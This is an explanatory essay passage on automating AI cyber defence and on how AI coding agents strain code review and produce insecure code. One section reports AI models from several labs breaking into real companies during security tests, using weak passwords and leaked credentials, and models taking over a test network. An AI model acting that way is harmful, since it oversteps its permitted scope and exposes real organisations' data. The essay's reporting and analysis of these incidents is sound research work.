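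However, the argument hardly applies to searching code before release, where defenders can work on a copy and confirm many of the flaws with a memory-error detector. A failed attack may also alert the target. That matters little to a criminal trying thousands of companies, but it could ruin the operation of a spy who wants to stay hidden for years.

### Five tests for a defensive action

Chismon offers five tests for the risk of automating a defensive action: its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table explains each test in plain language and applies it to two AI systems.

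| Test | Question | Summarises threat reports for analysts | Changes firewall rules by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | How much can the action affect? | One team's reading | Possibly the whole network |
| Impact | How bad could a mistake be? | An analyst misjudges a threat | Staff lose a service, or an attacker gets in |
| Criticality | How important are the affected systems? | No live system depends directly on the summary | Very, if the rule covers patient records |
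| Predictability | Can anyone foresee the result? | Mostly, since the output is always text | Not fully, since old systems may use connections nobody recorded |
| Reversibility | Can someone undo it? | Yes, by reading the original report | The rule, yes; the harm from an outage, perhaps not |

Chismon gives summarising threat reports as an example of a low-risk place to start, but an analyst who stops reading the originals won't notice what the summaries leave out.

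The firewall agent does badly on all five tests, but its owner could restrict it to blocking outside addresses that a trusted list already marks as malicious, for an hour at a time, and never let it touch connections between the hospital's own systems. That would limit its reach and make its mistakes easier to reverse. The tests can therefore help people design an automated defence as well as decide whether to allow one.

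### Cyber Shield

The NCSC is also working with the government's science and technology department on Cyber Shield, a national defence system built on the kind of AI agents that Chismon says nobody should rely on yet. Organisations would control "red" agents that probe their networks for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend them. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026), agents would also share what they learn across organisations and block known malicious domains nationwide.

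The project conflicts with Chismon's warning less than it first appears to. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, while fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC concedes that some functions need significant research progress, and it has set no timeline. Conventus Law describes a staged plan in which the agents first identify vulnerabilities and later repair them automatically. An agent that only reports a weakness does fairly well on Chismon's tests, unlike one that changes a power company's network. The NCSC can use agents that report weaknesses now and study those that change networks in controlled trials.

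Other official guidance is similar. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which several governments issued jointly, says agents can automate repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. NCSC New Zealand's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026) recommends AI for analysis, setting priorities and supporting defensive decisions.

Critics of Cyber Shield mostly doubt that the networks are ready for it. One specialist told SecurityBrief UK that the announcement "contains its own rebuttal", because it attributes many successful attacks to outdated systems and late updates, then proposes autonomous agents to fix them. Krell, a critic quoted in CPO Magazine, cites a National Audit Office finding that nearly a third of government IT is legacy technology, and that half the vulnerable systems have no fully funded repair plan. An agent cannot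 install patches for an old system if the supplier no longer issues them.

Krell also points out that an agent can't fix a system nobody knows exists. Cyber Shield's scanning could reveal some forgotten systems that face the internet, but it would probably miss an old router deep inside a water plant. Kevin Marriott of the training firm Immersive asks what will happen to the findings, which may "simply disappear into the abyss". These are good reasons to fund repairs alongside the agents, but they don't show that the research is a waste, especially since the research may take years.

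### Doing the basics instead

MalwareTech thinks organisations should stop trying to win an AI arms race. Fast, automated attacks have existed since at least 2003, when the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of machines it had infected every 8.5 seconds. The best protection is to remove the routes these attacks use, which works however fast the attacker moves.

Suppose an intruder takes over one laptop at the hospital. A technician once logged in to it remotely to fix a printer, using an account that controls the whole network. Windows kept a scrambled form of his password, called a hash, in memory. Many systems accept the hash in place of the password, so the intruder can copy it, log in elsewhere as the technician, and install ransomware on every machine.

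Ordinary measures that don't require AI can block this attack at several points. The hospital can forbid technicians from using such powerful accounts on staff laptops. A Windows feature called Credential Guard keeps the hashes where the intruder can't reach them. Another Windows feature gives each computer a different local administrator password, so that one stolen password doesn't give access to all of them. Firewall rules can stop laptops from connecting to one another.

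Break-ins by AI models during security tests, which came to light in the summer of 2026, give this view some support. Most used basic methods, and the models came from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes three cases from May in which Google's Gemini was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. The outside evaluator, Irregular, had left internet access on by mistake. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used login details it had found in a public repository in the other two.

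Anthropic's models also broke into three organisations by using weak passwords and services that required no login, according to Fortune (2026). In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Two of the three told Anthropic they hadn't noticed the activity, according to another Fortune (2026) report.

Stronger passwords and login checks would have closed these routes. But the models' use of easy routes doesn't show that they couldn't use harder ones, and they might have found another way in.

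There is now better evidence that AI models could take over networks. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest test network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. The network was hardened and had no planted flaw, but nobody was defending it and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. These results make part of MalwareTech's September argument out of date. MalwareTech had pointed out that Claude Mythos Preview took over a deliberately weak, undefended test network in only 3 of 10 attempts, at an estimated $8,000 to $42,000 per success.

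The NCSC's response still focused mostly on basics. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency told IT teams to expose less to the internet and patch within hours. That seems right for most organisations, because these measures also stop ordinary criminals. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports earlier NCSC advice that finding more flaws could make an organisation less secure if it has no process for fixing them.

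Basic security measures are only part of the answer. Organisations have known about weak passwords for decades and still have them, often because fixing old systems is expensive and disruptive. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for longstanding weaknesses that AI can exploit. Patching within hours may require more automation, since few hospitals could test and install every update that quickly by hand.

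### The cost of waiting for approval

Supporters of faster automation reply that waiting for a human check is also risky. Salesforce's *Spy vs. Spy at Machine Speed* describes a ransomware attack that a person started but an AI agent carried out alone, from exploring the network to encrypting and deleting the database. Salesforce, which sells AI agents, says such intrusions happen in milliseconds.

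That is an exaggeration for most attacks, but real attacks are still worryingly fast. MalwareTech cites the security firm CrowdStrike's estimate that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to another machine or a more powerful account. The fastest took 27 seconds. In many organisations the security team has to persuade other departments before it can act, which can take days. An AI system that only speeds up the first look at an alert won't help much if approval still takes days.

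Chismon's tests measure the danger of acting, so a defender also has to estimate the danger of waiting. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is genuine, *q* the chance that a genuine attacker spreads while a person checks it, *L* the loss if he does, and *C* the cost of responding to a false alarm. If an immediate response would stop the attack and the person would judge the alert correctly, acting at once is cheaper when

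*p* × *q* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose the hospital receives an alert that someone is copying password hashes from a laptop. One in five such alerts is genuine. Half of the real attackers spread through the network while the hospital checks the alert, and each attacker who spreads costs it £1 million. A false alarm costs £200 if the hospital isolates the laptop and £500,000 if it disconnects every ward.

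| Response | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the laptop | £100,000 | £160 |
| Disconnect every ward | £100,000 | £400,000 |

The hospital should isolate the laptop automatically but ask a person before disconnecting the wards. If more than half of the alerts were genuine, it would be better to disconnect the wards at once too. These numbers are invented, but they show how both sides can be right about different actions.

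MalwareTech rejects the AI arms race but favours automatic isolation in such cases, because you "can always reconnect an endpoint", meaning a laptop or other device, while a ransomware attack is harder to undo. Security products already isolate devices using fixed rules. AI would be more useful for ambiguous alerts, if it could separate real attacks from false alarms more accurately than those rules do. Reversible actions still need limits, since an attacker who learned what triggers isolation could set it off on hundreds of laptops at once.

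To decide how far to automate, defenders need to know how often an agent acts wrongly on live networks, how much harm it does before someone reverses the action, and how many attacks spread while people decide what to do. They could begin by letting the agent recommend actions without taking them, and comparing its choices with those of experienced staff. This would reveal bad judgements but not every unexpected outage the agent might cause, because it would not be making the changes it recommends.

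For actions that are easy to reverse, an organisation could then randomly assign similar alerts to automatic response or human approval and compare the total damage, including outages. Serious attacks are rare, so it would also need to hire testers to stage intrusions, starting from a compromised laptop. Running the same intrusions against networks with and without the basic protections would show how much an AI defender adds when those protections are already in place. If it stops many attacks that they miss and seldom causes an outage, the case for waiting becomes much weaker.

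## How review work grows with the amount of code

Waiting for approval also slows ordinary software development every day. A developer who waits two days for a colleague to review her change loses much less than a hospital under attack, but she may have several changes waiting at once. The wait can grow much faster than the amount of code, even if reviewers work as hard as before.

### A simple queue

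Suppose one engineer at the photo-sharing company reviews every change to the image library, and each review takes her an hour on average. If changes arrived at regular intervals and all took exactly an hour, nobody would have to queue until she ran out of time altogether. In practice three may arrive in one morning and none the next day, so a queue forms even though she has hours to spare. For the simplest kind of queue, the average time from submitting a change to the end of its review is

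*T* = *S* / (1 − *ρ*),

where *S* is the average time a review takes and *ρ* is the share of her reviewing time that the work uses up. The bottom of the fraction is her spare time, which is what lets her catch up after a busy morning. If it halves, *T* doubles.

| Extra work | Share of her reviewing time in use | Average time to a finished review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 3.3 hours |
| 21% | 85% | 6.7 hours |
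| 36% | 95% | 20 hours |
| 43% or more | 100% or more | Keeps growing |

These are hours of reviewing time. If she sets aside two hours a day for reviews, 20 hours means ten working days.

Longer changes slow review even more than additional changes do. If the number of changes rises by 25%, the reviewer goes from being busy 70% of the time to 87.5%, and the average time to get a change reviewed rises to 8 hours. If the number stays the same but each review takes 25% longer, she is also busy 87.5% of the time, but the average rises to 10 hours.

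The formula assumes that changes arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most reviews are short and a few are very long, that one person does them in order, and that authors never give up waiting. Real teams break all of these assumptions. An agent can submit a dozen changes at once, so changes bunch together more than the formula assumes. But most teams have several reviewers. If two engineers share a queue and either can take any change, the formula becomes *S* / (1 − *ρ*²). The average time is then 2 hours when they are 70% busy and 3.6 hours when they are 85% busy.

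Sharing a queue only works if both engineers know the code. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises data from 655 firms in which people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. A company with 200 engineers may therefore have dozens of small queues, some with only one or two qualified reviewers.

The formula can't predict a particular team's delays, but it shows why a moderate increase in code can cause a large problem. Such increases are common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 45% said that review capacity was their biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey.

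When reviewers run short of time, a company can let changes wait, find more hours for reviewing, spend less time on each change, or let some changes skip human review. Two large studies show companies making different choices.

### A company that tripled its pull requests

A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineering productivity with AI within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

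The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not split their work into smaller, easier-to-review pieces to meet the target.

The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, more than the number per developer, which implies that the company also had about 1.5 times as many active developers. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5 too. Hiring therefore added reviewers about as fast as developers, but the load on each reviewer still doubled because each developer was producing twice as much. He and colleagues' more cautious estimate is that AI increased pull requests per developer by a factor of about 1.5, but reviewers had to handle all the extra pull requests, whatever the cause.

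If those reviewers had started out 70% busy and kept spending the same time on each change, they would have needed about 145% of their reviewing time by the end. The company coped by changing how much human review each pull request received. The last column below multiplies the change in each share by 3.1 to give the change in the number of pull requests.

| Kind of review | Share before | Share after | Number of pull requests |
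|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | Up 2.4 times |
| Substantive human review | 39% | 21% | Up 1.7 times |
| Silent approval only | About 50% | About 50% | Up about 3 times |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | Up 9 times |
| AI review | 19% | 84% | Up 14 times |

People commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, even though the share they commented on nearly halved. The number with no human comment, including those approved silently, roughly quadrupled.

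The figure of 1.7 depends on the two baselines matching. The 3.1 compares April 2026 with January to April 2025. He and colleagues calculated the review shares for the same group of developers, but they don't say which months the 39% covers. They also report that substantive reviews peaked at about 48% of merged pull requests before the target was set. If 48% is the right starting point, the number of substantive reviews grew by a factor of only about 1.4. They also found that the median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, which supports a figure in this range.

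Each reviewer seems to have done about as much careful reviewing as before. The rest of the growth was in silent approvals, which roughly doubled for the median reviewer, and in changes that no colleague reviewed.

Careful reviews also became slower. Before the rush, 10% of the pull requests with substantive reviews took more than about 63 hours from the first saved change to merging or closing. That cut-off peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all pull requests, the same measure rose to 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. He and colleagues found that it fell because more changes were skipping the slow queue, not because reviewers had caught up.

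Fewer comments did not lead to an obvious rise in faults. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Authors were more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-written change, but the likelihood of submitting a new feature rose by almost the same amount, so they were probably just busier. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though it is only weak evidence about flaws that nobody has found yet.

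The company was also unusually well suited to speeding up coding with AI because it had many new codebases. In those, adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44%. In codebases from before 2022, the estimate was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. A bank whose main system is 20 years old may have much less new code to review.

### Slower reviews at 655 firms

Chen and Stratton studied many more companies, using records from Jellyfish, a firm whose software tracks engineering teams' work. Like the researchers at Meta, they compared how two groups changed over time. One group was firms that had adopted coding agents, and the other was firms that adopted them later or not at all. The timing of adoption probably had little to do with how fast a firm was growing, because security and legal approval takes much longer at some firms than at others.

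According to Woodruff, the November 2026 revision covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, with data up to August 2026. It reports these changes after a firm adopted agents:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
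| Tasks finished | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

These firms mostly found more hours for reviewing. In the simple queue, 35.7% more work raises a reviewer's workload from 70% to 95% of her capacity and makes the average review take six times as long. The average review time actually rose by only 56.1%, presumably because people who used to write code were now reviewing it. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment in the August version of their paper, so the extra hours seem to have come from existing staff.

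It also suggests the problem is specific to agents. Earlier AI assistants, such as autocomplete, raised the number of pull requests by only about 5%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

Two days before the summary appeared, Woodruff argued that most teams would respond to the increase in code by rubber-stamping it. After reading the revision, Woodruff instead saw the bottleneck as a safeguard "doing its job", since reviewers are catching bad code and sending it back. The August version offers some support for this view, as it found that a larger share of changes needed revisions and reviews had more comments after firms adopted agents.

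But reviewers probably put only slightly more work into each pull request. If total review labour rose by 43.4% and the number of pull requests by 35.7%, labour per pull request rose by about 6%. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer once they had begun, so much of the extra time was probably spent waiting, including for authors to make revisions.

The unchanged number of bug reports is also hard to interpret. Reviewers may have caught the extra faults, but these firms finished only slightly more work, so users had little new software to find bugs in. Woodruff adds that the paper has no data on outages, and that companies that pay to analyse their engineering may be more disciplined than most.

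### Why the two studies differ

The most obvious difference is the size of the increase in pull requests. A firm with 36% more can more or less keep up by moving some people from coding to review. The company in He and colleagues' study had 210% more and would have needed roughly three times as many hours of review. Its target also rewarded merged pull requests, which gave everyone a reason to approve them quickly. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

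The studies also measured different things, so one could find that review had increased and another that it had decreased, and both could be right. Suppose a team used to submit ten pull requests a week, and reviewers wrote five comments on each of four of them. Now it submits 31, and reviewers write ten comments on each of seven. The average number of comments per pull request has risen from 2 to 2.3, but the share of pull requests with any comments has fallen from 40% to 23%.

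Something similar happened at the company in the first study. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Individual reviews became slower and slightly fuller there too, but a smaller share of changes received a substantive review.

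The firms in Chen and Stratton's study may also be at an earlier stage. The other company's queue grew longer through 2025 before people began to bypass it in large numbers. Chen and Stratton count a firm as an adopter even if only some of its engineers use agents, so many of the 655 firms may not yet have faced a comparable surge in code to review.

Meta's experience fits this order of events. Adams and colleagues report that diffs per developer rose by 51% in a year, and that agents were responsible for more than 80% of the increase. The average diff that a person merged also contained 105.9% more significant lines of code. If both figures apply to the same developers, each was producing about 3.1 times as much code. Review work probably grew by less than that, because a change twice as long doesn't always take twice as long to read.

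At first, this delayed reviews. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting. Meta then built RADAR to let low-risk changes skip human review.

Other firms will have a strong financial reason to do the same. Woodruff describes a simulation in Chen and Stratton's revision that runs to 2031. If review continues at its present pace, firms produce 57.8% more software by then and output levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, they produce 341.4% more, or 2.8 times as much as in the first case. A five-year projection is very uncertain when the tools change every few months, but the gap is large enough that managers will want to speed up review.

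Woodruff worries about how companies will speed up review. A company can do so with smaller changes, better tests and tools that help people understand a change. It can also loosen its rules for automatic approval, or set a target for merging times that people then meet. Approval times fall either way, so a manager who tracks only those times can't tell which has happened.

### How much of the extra code reaches users

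If people have to review, test and release whatever AI writes, software output should rise by much less than the amount of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) with data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools privately.

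The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request often contains several commits.

| What they counted | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
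| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. The last figure therefore reflects only autocomplete, which raised releases by 10%, and agents that work alongside developers, which raised releases by 20% and lines of code by 741%.

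Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. At high values, a company with enough code would barely need people. The researchers estimate a value of 0.25, which is close enough to zero that neither can replace much of the other.

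To see what that means, let *C* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort that goes into checking and releasing it. Both start at 1 and matter equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

*Q* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

| Code | Human effort | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Beyond that, more code adds almost nothing until people put in more effort. The equal weights in this example are invented, and the model has several such stages in a row, but the same limit applies at each stage.

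This is good evidence that something people do after writing code holds back releases, but weaker evidence that review is the cause. Developers also have to test their programs, decide what to build next and choose when a version is ready, and the study doesn't separate these jobs from review. A count of releases also misses any increase in how much each release contains. The data come mostly from public projects, so they leave out much of the software that companies write for themselves.

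An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly describes 28 million automated runs recorded by CircleCI, a service that tests and builds software. Developers were very active on the separate copies of the code where they try out changes, but activity on the main codebase was flat or falling. The article also quotes Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, whose team found that verification, review and security had replaced coding as the slow steps.

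Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people were using more software. Since mid-2025, more new apps had appeared in most of the four marketplaces they studied, which included Apple's and Google's. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and more of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The apps may have been poor, or good apps may have been hard to find among so many others. If good apps were hard to find, faster review would mostly give people more apps to search through.

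### Agents' pull requests in open source

Open-source projects can't reassign salaried programmers to review, and a widely cited figure suggests that many have stopped reviewing code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to fairly popular GitHub projects and found that 61% had no recorded review.

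This figure may partly reflect which projects agents contribute to, because they submit many of their pull requests to projects where review seems to be rare. In projects for which Duma and colleagues had pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no review, compared with 35% of people's. Within the same project, maintainers do not seem to ignore agents' work more than people's.

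A second problem is that the 61% counts a pull request as reviewed if another AI system commented on it. The paper breaks down who did the reviewing, so readers can work out how many pull requests no person reviewed.

| Pull requests | No review of any kind | No human review |
|---|---|---|
| Agents', all projects | 61% | 84% |
| Agents', projects with both kinds | 29% | 70% |
| People's, the same projects | 35% | 69% |

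The unreviewed share of agents' work in this one dataset therefore ranges from 29% to 84%, depending on which projects are included and whether an AI review counts as a review. If a later study finds a share much lower than 61%, maintainers may have become more careful, but projects may also have switched on an AI reviewer, or the researchers may have chosen better-run projects. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same projects over time and count human reviews separately.

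Even a human review may involve little checking. In the projects where both people and agents wrote pull requests, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. Nearly all the other comments were classed as human review, a category that includes remarks such as "thanks".

The records can also understate how much checking took place. A maintainer may read a change carefully and merge it without leaving a review, and the developer who gave the agent its task may have checked the result before submitting it. Missing records are a sign of weak oversight, but they don't prove that nobody checked the code.

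### Who bears the cost

Suppose a volunteer maintains an image library in her spare time, and strangers send her 20 AI-written pull requests a month. Each takes ten minutes to produce and 45 minutes to review. The contributors spend a little over three hours in total, while she spends 15 hours reviewing and accepts two of the requests, which is seven and a half hours for each change she wanted. She could probably have got those two changes sooner by asking an agent for them herself.

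The numbers are invented, but maintainers do complain about this problem. Scientific American mentions open-source projects that have reported a rise in low-quality AI submissions, which take up their main developers' time. AI-written bug reports add to the same queue. Reviewing AI-generated code can also take more back-and-forth. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Inside their own company, He and colleagues found no such difference, perhaps because the company's developers already knew the codebase.

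*Who Pays the Review Cost?* also surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience of code review. They did not generally want to reject a pull request just because AI had written it. They cared more about whether it was limited in scope and whether the contributor understood it, had tested it and would maintain it. When these things are missing, the reviewer has to supply them or reject the change. The paper calls the missing work "reviewability debt". This seems a better guide to reviewers' workload than the number of AI-written lines, because a careful contributor who uses AI may create very little work for others.

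Companies at least pay their reviewers, but often the author of a change still saves time while a colleague spends it checking the code, and the author gets the credit when the pull request is merged. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 42% of respondents felt pressure to review faster more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13% felt it less often. Reviewing now left 56% more mentally drained, while 24% disagreed that it did. One interviewee said of authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another kept hearing developers ask, "When do I do my own work?"

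The companies also pay, probably more for the checking than for the AI. He and colleagues report that in April 2026 the company spent an average of $856 on Claude Code for each developer who submitted pull requests. Each of them submitted about 44, so the AI cost roughly $19 per pull request, probably less than half an hour of an engineer's time. Halving that cost would save the company less than helping reviewers understand each change 15 minutes sooner.

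Junior developers and newcomers may lose the most in the long run. Most of Newman and colleagues' respondents (62%) said their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before, while 19% disagreed. One interviewee felt like "just a pass through" to the author's AI model.

Open-source maintainers can limit their review work by being stricter with contributors they don't know. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of 294 projects in which the merge rate for one-time contributors' pull requests was 18% lower than the researchers would otherwise have expected. Some of that fall may reflect worse contributions. The paper also cites an older study, which found that casual contributors made up 49% of all contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote under 2% of the commits. A project that stopped accepting their work would lose very little code and give its reviewers more time,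 but it would also turn away about half of the people who might have become its next maintainers.

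## Whether reviewers catch the faults in AI-written code

Records of approvals and comments show how much reviewing people do, but not how many faults they catch. Extra hours of review are worth paying for only if the code has serious faults and the reviewers can find them.

### How often the code is wrong or insecure

In 2021, researchers found that about 40% of the code GitHub Copilot wrote for security-sensitive tasks was vulnerable. Models have improved a great deal since then, but in recent tests they still produce working code far more often than working code that is also secure.

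Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, collected 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one, and had six coding agents rewrite it from a description of what it should do. The descriptions never mentioned security. Each vulnerability had three tasks: rewriting the affected functions, the whole files that contained them, and a larger part of the codebase. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

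In one task, agents had to rebuild the part of a Java application that imports files in YAML, a common text format for data. The model Kimi K3 used the standard YAML reader, which attackers can abuse because by default it lets whoever wrote the file choose what kinds of object the program creates. Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks of its own, and its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted reader and passed all the tests.

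Claude Fable 5 did best overall, but its code both worked and was secure in only 25.1% of tasks. Wu and colleagues also reran four of the other agents with one extra sentence asking for secure code.

| Agent | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
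| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

A reminder about security nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score and barely affected how often its code worked, so a company that doesn't ask for security is missing an easy improvement. Even with the reminder, more than half of the attempts failed.

These rates do not mean that three quarters of ordinary AI-written code is vulnerable, because every task comes from a place where earlier developers had left a vulnerability, and Wu and colleagues favoured the harder cases. The original code would have scored zero, so the benchmark can't show whether agents make more mistakes than people do. Agents do repeat many of the mistakes that developers made. When security experts examined failed attempts, they found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI have since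 released stronger models, which may do better.

Shorter tasks give much lower failure rates. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, tested 32 models on CWEval, a set of 119 small programming tasks. Among the newest flagship models from seven developers, 13% to 28% of programs worked but were insecure. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, report that Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote working, secure code for CWEval tasks 92.1% of the time. Their system gave the model descriptions of likely weaknesses and then tested its code for them. That result and Wu and colleagues' 25.1% come from studies that differ far more in their tasks and the help they gave the models than in the models themselves, so a single "vulnerability rate" for AI-written code means very little.

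Upgrading to a newer model usually helps, but it can also bring back old problems. In one CWEval task, earlier models wrote code that searched a text for a fixed phrase. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that treated the phrase as a regular expression, which describes a pattern to match. This made the search more capable, but it also let an attacker submit a pattern that ties up the server.

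### Faults that are hard to see in the code

The type of mistake matters to reviewers as much as the number of mistakes. In Wu and colleagues' tests, agents did best on memory safety, where 34.3% of attempts worked and were secure. A careful programmer would prevent those flaws anyway with a local check, such as comparing an image's declared size with the actual data. Agents did worst at withholding private information (0.7%) and at refusing to fetch data from addresses an attacker had chosen (2.4%), and the reminder hardly helped with either.

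Those last two seem to differ because they depend on an unwritten policy. If the photo company's album page sends visitors each picture's location, the code may look normal. A reviewer has to know that the company promised to keep locations private, and then notice that a line is missing.

Some of these mistakes are easier to prevent than to find. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested AI-written code that checks signed login tokens, which should accept only the signing method it expects. Of the programs that worked, 73% of the Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python programs. The Python library requires the developer to name the signing method before it reads a token, which makes the mistake hard for the model to make. Adding such a requirement to a library can save reviewers from looking for the same omission in every program that uses it.

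### Faults in merged code

Benchmarks leave out the checking that happens before a change is merged. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, all in fairly popular Python projects. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

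This is more reassuring than the benchmarks, but the comparison favours agents in two ways. Projects had already closed 2,135 of the agents' 9,428 pull requests without merging them, which probably removed some of the worst code. Agents also mostly received repetitive, well-defined tasks. The data end in November 2025, so they cover older agents, and some bugs may not have been found yet.

Contrary evidence comes from a late-2025 report by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer. Its widely repeated claim is that AI-written pull requests contain 1.7 times as many issues as human-written ones. The company ran its own product on 470 open-source pull requests and counted the issues it flagged. Some of these were probably false alarms, and because the count was per pull request, AI-written changes may have had more issues only because they were longer. The claim may still be right, but this count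 is weaker evidence than a count of faults that developers confirmed and fixed.

### How well people find faults

In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people found about two thirds of the faults in unfamiliar code. They had been told to look for faults and had nothing else to do, whereas a reviewer at work usually doesn't know whether a change contains a fault.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) followed 917 students who solved programming exercises with AI-generated code, some of which contained planted bugs such as a wrong operator or number. The students succeeded in about 90% of sessions. But they could test and repair the code as they went, so this success rate doesn't measure how many of the bugs they would have noticed in a review.

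*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) describes an experiment closer to real review. Each of 385 participants reviewed a code change and decided whether to accept a proposed revision, which was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling the revision as the work of a person or an AI made no detectable difference. This suggests that marking which changes AI wrote won't by itself make reviewers more careful, and that simpler changes would help more. The experiment did not vary how much time participants had, so it can't show how much worse they do in a hurry.

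Smaller experiments on how authorship labels affect review have had mixed results. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the changes were labelled as machine-written. In another, 28 students checked code more thoroughly, by some measures, when they knew that a language model had written it.

Giving reviewers an AI-written review to start from may not help them find serious faults either. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, cite a controlled study in which AI reviews drew expert developers' attention to particular places in the code. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The AI reviewers in that study were older than today's, but people may still check what the AI flagged and skip the rest. Longer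 explanations may make this worse. In an experiment described in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), developers trusted an AI reviewer more when its explanations were longer, although they did not always accept more of its recommendations.

Tools that help people understand a change look more promising. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) mentions a small experiment with 11 practitioners and students. A tool that traced how a change affected other code helped them review quickly and find more bugs.

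### What reviewers want to see before approving

Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Their respondents are apparently the same 239 people surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

| Reviewer's answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
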